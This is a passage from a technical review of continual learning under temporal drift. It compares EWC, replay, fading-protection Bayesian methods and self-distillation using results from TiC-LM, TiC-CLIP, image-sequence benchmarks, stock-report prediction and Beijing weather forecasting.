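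On Stack Overflow and PyTorch, EWC cancelled nearly all the benefit of tripling the new text each month. Fine-tuning in the shorter runs, with 220 billion tokens, had nearly the same regrets as EWC with 440 billion. The fine-tuning regrets were 0.041, 0.073 and 0.156 on Stack Overflow, and 0.057, 0.072 and 0.219 on PyTorch.

The results for mathematics and PyTorch were consistent across model sizes and budgets. In the 220-billion-token runs, at both 1 and 3 billion weights, EWC again beat fine-tuning on every measure for mathematics and lost on every measure for PyTorch. On Stack Overflow, EWC had higher forward regret than fine-tuning in all three settings, but lower backward regret at 3 billion weights and 220 billion tokens (0.033 compared with 0.041).

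The NumPy results show no clear pattern. In the longest runs, EWC was slightly worse on old versions of the documentation and slightly better on current and future ones. With 220 billion tokens, EWC was better on all three measures for the model with 3 billion weights and worse on all three for the model with 1 billion.

On Wikipedia, whether EWC helped or hurt on future text depended on the amount of training. With 220 billion tokens and 3 billion weights, EWC lowered forward regret from 0.085 to 0.083 on changed passages and from 0.072 to 0.069 on unchanged ones. With 440 billion tokens, it raised both by 0.002. These differences matter little in practice, but they go in the direction expected from the example with one drifting quantity, since old data helped slightly when there was less new text and stopped helping when there was more.

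### How well speed of change explains the pattern

The clearest cases support the prediction that protection hurts where change is fast and helps where it is slow. Programming answers and PyTorch's documentation change quickly as new versions appear, while most mathematics stays correct. But the prediction also depends on how fast a domain changes relative to the noise in each slice, and nobody has measured either for the domains in the benchmark. Li and colleagues also judged which domains evolve quickly partly by how strongly the results depended on the date of the training data, so the results don't test the prediction independently.

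Results also depend on how much relevant text each crawl contains. For mathematics, fine-tuning's regret is highest on past questions and lowest on future ones. The average for past questions draws mostly on models from late in the sequence, and the average for future questions mostly on models from early in it, so fine-tuned models got worse at mathematics, relative to the reference model, as they trained on more months. The newer crawls were less useful for learning mathematics, although mathematics itself had not changed. Li and colleagues found that crawls from before February 2016 were the most valuable for this test.

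Similarly, fine-tuned models improved on NumPy's documentation until 2016 and then gradually forgot it, because text about NumPy is most prominent in the earlier crawls. EWC can help in such cases, even though the model will be judged on future questions, because it preserves knowledge of a subject that users still ask about but later training data covers less. In Wild-Time, by contrast, the training and test data for each task came from the same source.

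PyTorch is the opposite case, because crawls from before its release in 2016 can't contain anything about it. A method that holds the model near its earlier weights therefore preserves knowledge that is irrelevant to the test. PyTorch also changes quickly, which favours new data too, and the benchmark can't separate this effect from that of where the useful text is found.

### What replay preserves and what it costs

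Li and colleagues also tested replay, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. In one version, half of each month's tokens came from the new crawl and the other half were spread equally over all earlier months. In another, every month so far got an equal share, so by the end the newest month supplied less than 1 per cent of the training text. They combined some methods with a learning rate whose peak declined from month to month instead of returning to the same value.

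The table shows regret on general web text for the 3-billion-parameter model. Retraining means training a new model from scratch about every two years and using the latest one. All the other methods used 440 billion tokens.

| Method | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Fine-tuning, falling rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
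| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, falling rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Half replay beat EWC on all three measures. It removed most of the forgetting, while EWC removed only a third of it and did slightly worse on new text. A falling learning rate alone prevented nearly as much forgetting as EWC and did better on new text. EWC's poor results on new text are therefore partly a weakness of the method and not just the result of an unavoidable tradeoff between retaining old knowledge and learning new text.

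Every method that reduced forgetting still had higher current and forward regret than fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning was the best of these methods for someone who cares only about recent and future web pages in general.

Half replay with a falling rate, an option for users who also need good performance on old text, nearly matched retraining on that text and beat it on current and future text. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as much compute. Part of its advantage on new text comes from monthly updates, since a retrained model can be up to two years out of date. It had also seen more text than any single retrained model. With 220 billion tokens, the same replay method was worse than retraining on all three measures, at 0.025, 0.055 and 0.171. The comparison leaves out the storage needed for old data.

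The effect of replay also depended on the domain. The next table shows forward regret for different shares of old text in each month's training data, using the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 220 billion tokens without a falling learning rate.

| Share of old text | Stack Overflow | PyTorch | NumPy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.219 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| 10 per cent | 0.160 | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
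| 50 per cent | 0.170 | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 90 per cent | 0.183 | 0.268 | 0.051 | −0.004 |

Replaying more old text steadily worsened results on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, and improved them on mathematics and NumPy. Replay trains on old pages instead of relying on Fisher values, so errors in those values can't explain this pattern. Old text is more useful in some domains than in others, whichever method preserves it.

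Replaying old text can cause losses even if the text itself does no harm, because it takes the place of new text. In the 440-billion-token runs, half replay used about 1.5 billion new tokens a month, half as many as fine-tuning in the same runs but 50 per cent more than fine-tuning in the shorter runs. Its forward regret on PyTorch was 0.189, between fine-tuning's 0.175 in the same runs and 0.219 in the shorter ones, as expected from the amounts of new text. On Stack Overflow it was 0.158, no better than fine-tuning in the shorter runs, so the old text may have done some harm there. EWC displaces no new text, yet its forward regret on PyTorch was 0.211, higher than half replay's.

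Models needed less replay to retain factual knowledge. On the Wikipedia tests, they often did best on a given month's passages years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay, evidently because later crawls repeat many of the same facts. With a falling learning rate, fine-tuning and half replay did equally well on old changed passages, and both had a backward regret of 0.010.

### Earlier results on images and captions

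TiC-LM builds on *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that applies the same approach to CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. The largest TiC-CLIP dataset contains 12.7 billion image–caption pairs collected from the web between 2014 and 2022, divided into seven slices. The main test is retrieval, in which the model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

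Garg and colleagues tested EWC on a medium-sized version of this dataset. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct match came first.

| Method | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.7 | 26.4 | 14.9 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 14.8 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| EWC, λ = 400 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

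No EWC penalty strength beat fine-tuning on any measure, and stronger penalties did worse even on old data, where the penalty is meant to preserve performance. A likely reason is that the models were still far from fully trained. The first slice received only a seventh of the training budget, whereas the language models in TiC-LM had already trained on 110 billion tokens before EWC applied any penalty. An undertrained network can improve on old images by training on new ones, and a penalty that keeps its weights close to their early values hinders that improvement.

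Replay did much better. In the next table, Garg and colleagues compare fine-tuning with replay of all the old data. Both methods started from the previous model and used the same compute. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, and RedCaps contains images from Reddit. Each cell gives the fine-tuning result first, then the replay result.

| Dataset | Backward | Current | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
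| YFCC | 42.2 / 66.4 | 48.4 / 60.2 | 23.7 / 27.6 |
| RedCaps | 33.0 / 48.9 | 33.6 / 43.2 | 27.5 / 33.4 |
| Web images, large | 52.6 / 62.1 | 58.4 / 57.3 | 41.1 / 41.2 |
| Web images, extra large | 63.1 / 70.7 | 68.9 / 68.5 | 56.8 / 57.1 |

On the two smaller datasets, old data improved every measure, including forward performance by 4 to 6 points. On the web images, it improved backward performance by 8 to 10 points but made almost no difference to forward performance. These results again fit the prediction that old data is most useful when new data is scarce. Each slice of YFCC has only two to four million pairs, and the model trained on them about ten times or more, so older images probably also reduced overfitting.

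Garg and colleagues found that replaying all the old data worked best overall. On the large set of web images, retraining from scratch at every step reached 64.3, 58.6 and 41.8 per cent, but used about four times as much compute as replay. Giving every time slice an equal share of the training data is less attractive in TiC-LM, because its longer sequence has 114 slices and the newest one would get very little.

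### Updating language models in 2026

Recent experiments on updating language models have mostly omitted EWC. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) consider penalties like EWC's to require too many computing resources for large language models. Other studies from 2026 still provide evidence about how much forgetting there is to prevent and about methods that restrict updates in similar ways.

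Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found little forgetting for continual learning methods to prevent. They trained six existing language models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages crawled after each model's original training data ended. They used no protection against forgetting. They then tested the models on questions based on daily news. Averaged over the six models, F1 rose by 0.043 on news from after each model's cutoff and by 0.027 on news from before it.

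Repeated pages probably explain the improvement on older news. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the web addresses in the new crawls had already appeared in an earlier one, so training on them works as a form of unplanned replay. The crawls in TiC-LM also repeat pages, and its fine-tuned models still forgot a good deal. But those models went through 113 updates instead of one, and the forgetting was greatest on the full text of old crawls, not on facts.

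Models also lost correct answers on individual questions, which the averages don't show. The model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26 per cent of the true-or-false questions about older news, and from right to wrong on 9 per cent. Across all the settings that Öncel and colleagues tried, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. A method that prevented those losses without slowing learning would still be useful.

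Atreya and colleagues saw more forgetting when they removed most of the repetition from their new Wikipedia data by keeping only sentences that editors had added or changed. After training on this data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on questions about the old version fell from 50.2 to 43.0 per cent. Mixing in randomly chosen old text, at about a fifth of each batch, raised accuracy to 46.2 per cent. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 54.3 to 11.7 per cent. This is below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in the required format as well as the facts.

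*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) reports the closest test of a protective constraint. Choi updated a 1-billion-weight Llama model with about 200 changed Wikidata facts a month for 24 months. The updates used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A variant, O-LoRA, pushes each update to be perpendicular to earlier updates so that new learning interferes less with old. Averaged over the two years, accuracy on all facts taught so far was 64.4 per cent with O-LoRA, 65.7 per cent with ordinary LoRA and 84.6 per cent with replay of all earlier facts. Replay with more added weights reached 97.9 per cent.

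O-LoRA thus failed even at retaining old facts, the task it was designed for. The overlap between new and old updates grew steadily, which suggests the method was running out of directions that earlier updates had not used. Choi cautions that different settings might have given better results. The experiment measured memory of past updates, so it doesn't show how O-LoRA affects predictions about later months.

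*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why replay works better. For a simplified one-layer language model, it derives that regularisation penalties change only how fast the weights approach their final values, whereas replay changes the final values. This can't be true of every penalty, because a quadratic penalty with a fixed anchor also changes where a weight settles. It does hold for a penalty of constant strength whose anchor moves to the latest weights after every update. Under that penalty, if each new slice of data favours the same value for a weight, the weight eventually reaches that value, only more slowly. Replay keeps the old data in the loss, so the weights settle on a compromise between old and new data for as long as replay continues.

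## Whether other uses of old data beat fine-tuning

If EWC and SI do badly on new data because their protection is permanent, protection that fades should do better. Partial replay did better than their penalties on malware and web text, but it differs from a penalty in other ways besides how long the protection lasts. A more direct test is to keep the penalty, or the Bayesian reasoning behind it, and reduce the weight of old evidence over time.

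### Letting importance fade

Online EWC does this through its decay factor γ, which shrinks the stored Fisher values at each new slice. Suppose every slice gives some weight a Fisher value of 1. Without decay, the total is 10 after ten slices and 100 after a hundred. With γ = 0.5, the total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and levels off at 2. Schwarz and colleagues also apply γ when they compute the next penalty, so the penalty's strength levels off at 0.5 × 2 = 1. With λ = 1, all the old slices together count as much as the new one.

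In general, the total levels off at 1/(1 − γ) times one slice's value, and each new slice moves the weight a fraction 1 − γ of the way to its own optimum. Setting γ to 0.3 therefore gives the discounted average that beat both fine-tuning and the running average when the quantity rose by 0.1 a year. Under steady drift, the weight ends up 1/(1 − γ) slices behind the slice it has to predict. This lag is two slices for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.95, the value Schwarz and colleagues used, it is twenty slices, so a model couldn't keep up with fast monthly change.

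Schwarz and colleagues added the decay for a different reason. Their networks visited the same tasks several times, and γ partly removes a task's earlier contribution before the network learns it again. They found that a lower γ could improve overall results in this setting by leaving the network more room to improve on each visit. They also rescaled every task's Fisher values to the same overall size, because a network that gives its chosen actions very high probability in one game would otherwise protect that game more than the others.

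None of this tests drift, because the old tasks stayed valid. Nor did the decay restore the networks' ability to learn new Atari games.

### Widening the uncertainty between slices

EWC uses the posterior from the old data as the prior for the new. A Bayesian filter first widens that posterior, because the best weights may have moved since the last slice, and then updates on the new data. In *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data*, Kurle, Cseke and colleagues (2020) proposed two such widening steps for neural networks, one that forgets old evidence and one that lets the weights diffuse at random. They report that these improved predictions on non-stationary data.

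In that work, the speed of the drift is a fixed setting. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, estimate it from the data instead. Let a weight have mean μ and variance σ² after the last update, and let μ₀ and σ₀² be its mean and variance before any training. The filter replaces the first pair with:

new mean = γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀

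new variance = γ²σ² + (1 − γ²)σ₀²

A γ of 1 means no drift, and a γ of 0 resets the weight to its starting distribution. For example, suppose μ = 2, σ² = 0.01, μ₀ = 0, σ₀² = 1 and γ = 0.9. The mean moves to 1.8 and the variance rises to about 0.2. If new data then gives an estimate of the weight with noise variance 0.04, Bayes' rule moves the weight 83 per cent of the way to that estimate. Had the variance stayed at 0.01, the weight would move only 20 per cent of the way.

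For each new batch, the method starts γ at 1 and adjusts it to make the batch's labels more probable. It keeps γ high if the batch fits the current model and lowers γ if the batch fits badly.

Galashov and colleagues tested the method on sequences of tasks with 10,000 images each. In one sequence the pixels were reordered for each task, and in others the images were given new random labels. They measured accuracy on each batch before the network trained on it, so remembering old tasks did not by itself raise the score. Soft resets beat complete resets in every sequence, even though only the complete resets used information about when the task changed. The estimated γ fell sharply when the task changed.

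In another test, with 200 tasks and partly random labels, all the methods did about equally well when tasks were short, but soft resets did better than ordinary gradient descent as tasks got longer. The version that tracked the uncertainty of every weight did best. It could also learn a separate γ for each weight, which would suit a network in which some weights need to change faster than others. The simpler versions did considerably worse with a separate γ for each weight than with one per layer.

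However, the gains may come from repairing the network's general ability to learn rather than from discarding outdated evidence. Long sequences of this kind can damage that ability, and pulling the weights towards their starting values helps to restore it. Galashov and colleagues designed the method to address this damage.

*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) limits the evidence to the last N datasets. When a new dataset arrives, the method multiplies in its likelihood using Bayes' rule and divides out the likelihood of the dataset that leaves the window. Exact division would need the old data, so the method assumes that each dataset contributed equally and removes one N-th of the accumulated evidence. As a result, old data fades out gradually instead of disappearing after N steps.

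Each weight's variance acts as its learning rate. With an unlimited window, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/t and learning eventually stops, which Bonnet and colleagues call catastrophic remembering. With a finite window, the evidence about a weight levels off at N times what one dataset provides. Online EWC reaches the same limit with γ = 1 − 1/N, so the two methods forget at much the same rate despite their different derivations. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to weights that can only be +1 or −1, and warns that a large N can make the network rigid again.

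Bonnet and colleagues report that their method beat established ones on 200 permuted-MNIST tasks, in accuracy and in the ability to learn further tasks. It also did better on CIFAR-100. A third test used animal families whose species changed from task to task, which is somewhat closer to drift. But neither they nor Galashov and colleagues used data ordered by calendar time. Their results show that letting old evidence fade keeps a network able to learn, but a model needs more than that to predict next year's data.

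### Starting from history without protecting it

Old data can also be used just to find a good starting point, which later training is free to change. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) compared 16 ways of using a series of past datasets to do well on the last one. The methods can train on some data from the last period, so the benchmark measures current performance, not forward performance.

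Five of the sequences are artificial. Each has four slices of small photographs, with 16,000 images in the first three slices and 4,000 in the last. The changes between slices include rotated images, a red tint, new kinds of object within each class, and "label flips", which swap the classes so that every old label becomes wrong. The sixth sequence is the yearbook portraits, divided into decades. Its final round of training uses about 2,200 portraits from 2000–2013. The table gives percentage accuracy on the last slice, averaged over 12 network designs.

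| Sequence | Last slice only | All slices pooled | History pooled, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned slice by slice | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, label flip, rotation | 54 | 51 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Rotation, noise, label flip | 54 | 19 | 61 | 61 | 59 |
| Rotation that depends on class | 59 | 57 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| Red tint | 55 | 65 | 67 | 66 | 64 |
| New kinds of object | 40 | 48 | 51 | 53 | 52 |
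| Yearbook portraits | 82 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 93 |

The second row compares two uses of old data. The label flip comes last, so all 16,000 older images now have wrong labels. Pooling them with the new images gave 19 per cent accuracy, far worse than training on the new images alone. Training on the old images first and then on the new ones gave 61 per cent, seven points better than training on the new images alone. The network had learned useful visual features from the old images, and fine-tuning corrected its labelling. Training the output layer alone before the rest of the network raised accuracy to 64 per cent, as one would expect when only the labels have changed.

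On the artificial sequences, pooling the history and then fine-tuning was within two points of going through the slices in order. Ji and colleagues conclude that methods that use the order of the data currently offer no significant benefit. The portraits are a partial exception, because slice-by-slice fine-tuning beat the pooled start by five points. Portraits from the 1990s are much closer to the final period than those from the 1950s (1.13 against 1.77 on a scale of pixel differences where 1 means no shift). A network that goes through the decades in order therefore trains on the most similar portraits just before it reaches the last slice. But the pooled start also reached 93 per cent when the output layer trained first, so order isn't essential even for the portraits.

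Ji and colleagues treat gaps of up to two points as ties, but EWC scored one or two points below slice-by-slice fine-tuning on all six sequences. EWC did beat training on the last slice alone every time. Without fine-tuning in the comparison, readers might have credited that gain to EWC's penalty, which protects earlier learning. But plain fine-tuning has no such penalty and did slightly better, so the gain came from the earlier training rather than from the penalty.

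### Predicting where the data is heading

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift*, aim to prepare a model for the next slice of data before it sees that slice, by having it learn how the data has been changing. "Domain generalisation" means training a model to work on a kind of data it has not seen, here data from later periods.

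The EvoS method summarises each period by statistics of the network's internal features. An attention module, the component that language models use to relate the words in a sequence, processes these statistics over windows of different lengths and learns how they change. It then generates the statistics for the current period, which EvoS uses to standardise the features.

Suppose the average of one feature was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three successive periods. A model that had learned the trend would predict 1.6 for the fourth. A portrait with a value of 1.9 would then count as 0.3 above average, the same as a portrait with 1.7 in the third period, and the classifier could treat the two alike. This corrects for changing inputs but not, by itself, for a changed link between inputs and labels, because the classifier still gives the same answer to the same standardised features.

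Xie and colleagues report that EvoS was effective on several real image and text datasets, and their published code includes Wild-Time's portraits, headlines and paper titles. Like the straight line fitted to the drifting quantity, EvoS uses the direction of change, which EWC and SI discard. However, its forecast will be wrong when the trend changes direction.

### Anchoring a model to its previous predictions

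The results so far favour weak or fading protection, but one study seems to favour a strong link to the past. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict from an American company's annual report to the stock-market regulator whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on about 500 reports a year from 2015 to 2020, in order, and the researchers tested it on past and future years after each update.

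In self-distillation, the model from the previous year acts as a teacher, and training pulls the new model's predictions towards the teacher's. Accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent by the end of the sequence, the highest of the eight methods. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Another method, Cartridges, left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on memory on all the reports so far. It scored between 55 and 58 per cent on both past and future years.

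The 62 per cent score is weaker evidence than it looks. Each year has only 50 test reports and the test years end in 2020, so the last test on a future year seems to use only the 2020 reports. With 50 reports, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 49 to 75 per cent. Self-distillation also scored only about 50 per cent on past years, where a model that had learned lasting patterns should have done better too. If most of the tested shares moved in the same direction in one year, a model that usually predicted that direction could score well by luck.

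The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high. Ordinary fine-tuning collapsed at that rate, so it used the lower one. With about 16 update steps a year, it may have changed the model very little.

Self-distillation failed at a second task, which was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next. Its score on unchanged facts also fell, from about 0.30 to 0.15. When the researchers removed ambiguous edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the score on unchanged facts no longer fell, but neither self-distillation nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the new facts. Two reinforcement-learning methods did learn some, raising the score on the final month from 0.17 to about 0.22. One of them also uses a form of self-distillation, so tying a model to its earlier predictions doesn't always prevent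 it from learning new facts.

### Forecasting when the seasons return

Protecting old knowledge is more likely to help with weather data, because seasons repeat. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (Hallak and Kem, 2025) uses hourly measurements from 12 stations in Beijing. In federated learning, each station trains a model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The model first trained on a full year of data and then on 11 successive seasons from 2014 to early 2017. It forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) and wind speed over the next six hours.

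In the table, "current" is the error on the last fifth of each season after training on the first four fifths, so it measures how well the model forecasts the near future. "All" is the final model's average error over the seasons. Lower is better, and the differences between repeated runs were small.

| Method | Temperature, current | Temperature, all | PM2.5, current | PM2.5, all | Wind, current | Wind, all |
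|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 136.7 | 141.8 |
| EWC | 50.5 | 50.7 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 137.8 | 134.3 |
| Online EWC | 44.2 | 44.5 | 79.4 | 75.6 | 137.0 | 133.6 |
| SI | 43.6 | 43.9 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 137.1 | 133.8 |
| Replay | 42.6 | 42.4 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 135.6 | 132.2 |

Replay beat fine-tuning in every column, lowering the error over all seasons by 6 to 8 per cent and the current error by 1 to 2 per cent. SI and both forms of EWC gave better current forecasts than fine-tuning for pollution but worse ones for temperature and wind. Over all seasons they beat fine-tuning, except for ordinary EWC on temperature.

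By Hallak and Kem's definitions, the "current" and "all" errors should differ only by the amount of forgetting, but the published numbers don't match those definitions. For online EWC on pollution, the reported forgetting is almost zero, yet the two errors differ by nearly four units. The two columns are therefore best read separately.

The temperature results come close to a test of fading protection on real dated data. Ordinary EWC always tied the weights to the model from the first year, and its current error was 17 per cent higher than fine-tuning's. Online EWC updated its anchor after every season and let old importance values decay, and its error was only 2 per cent higher. We would expect this difference if permanent protection causes the harm. But the moving anchor may matter more than the decay, and the penalty strengths were very different, at 10 billion and 800,000. Hallak and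 Kem also chose the settings to bring forgetting close to zero, which favours strong penalties over accurate current forecasts.

Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, removed the division into seasons. The model received one continuous stream of data and updated only when a station's forecast errors stayed unusually high. The average scores over three targets and three forecast lengths (lower is better) were 0.189 for fine-tuning, 0.183 for SI, 0.180 for EWC and 0.176 for ordinary replay. EWC beat fine-tuning in all nine combinations of target and forecast length. The best score, 0.156, came from a form of replay that permanently keeps examples from the first year alongside a small store of recent ones.

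But methods that protect old knowledge have an advantage under this score, because it adds the error on the incoming stream to the increase in error on the first year's data. A model with a stream error of 0.15 whose error on the first year's data has risen by 0.03 scores 0.18. A model that forecasts worse, with a stream error of 0.16, but has forgotten nothing gets a better score of 0.16. The published averages combine the two parts, so they don't show whether EWC improved the forecasts or only preserved accuracy on the first year's data. A model that never updated scored 0.188, slightly better than fine-tuning.

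### What separates these cases from the failures

Old data helps in the Beijing case partly because the seasons recur, but also because the model's inputs include the time of year as well as recent conditions. One set of weights can therefore represent both January and July, so old and new examples rarely contradict each other, much as in permuted MNIST. After a label flip, by contrast, no single set of weights can fit both the old and new examples.

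Whether old data helps also depends on how noisy the data is. A single year of company reports is weak evidence about share prices, so a method that combines evidence from several years could plausibly help if the underlying patterns change slowly. Averaging beat the latest estimate of the drifting quantity under these conditions. But when a fact on Wikipedia changes, one reliable example contains the whole new answer, and any pull towards the old answer introduces error.

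Even where old data is useful, a penalty may be a poor way to use it. On the Beijing data, replay gave better current forecasts than three penalty methods (EWC, online EWC and SI) for all three targets, although all four methods used the same past data.
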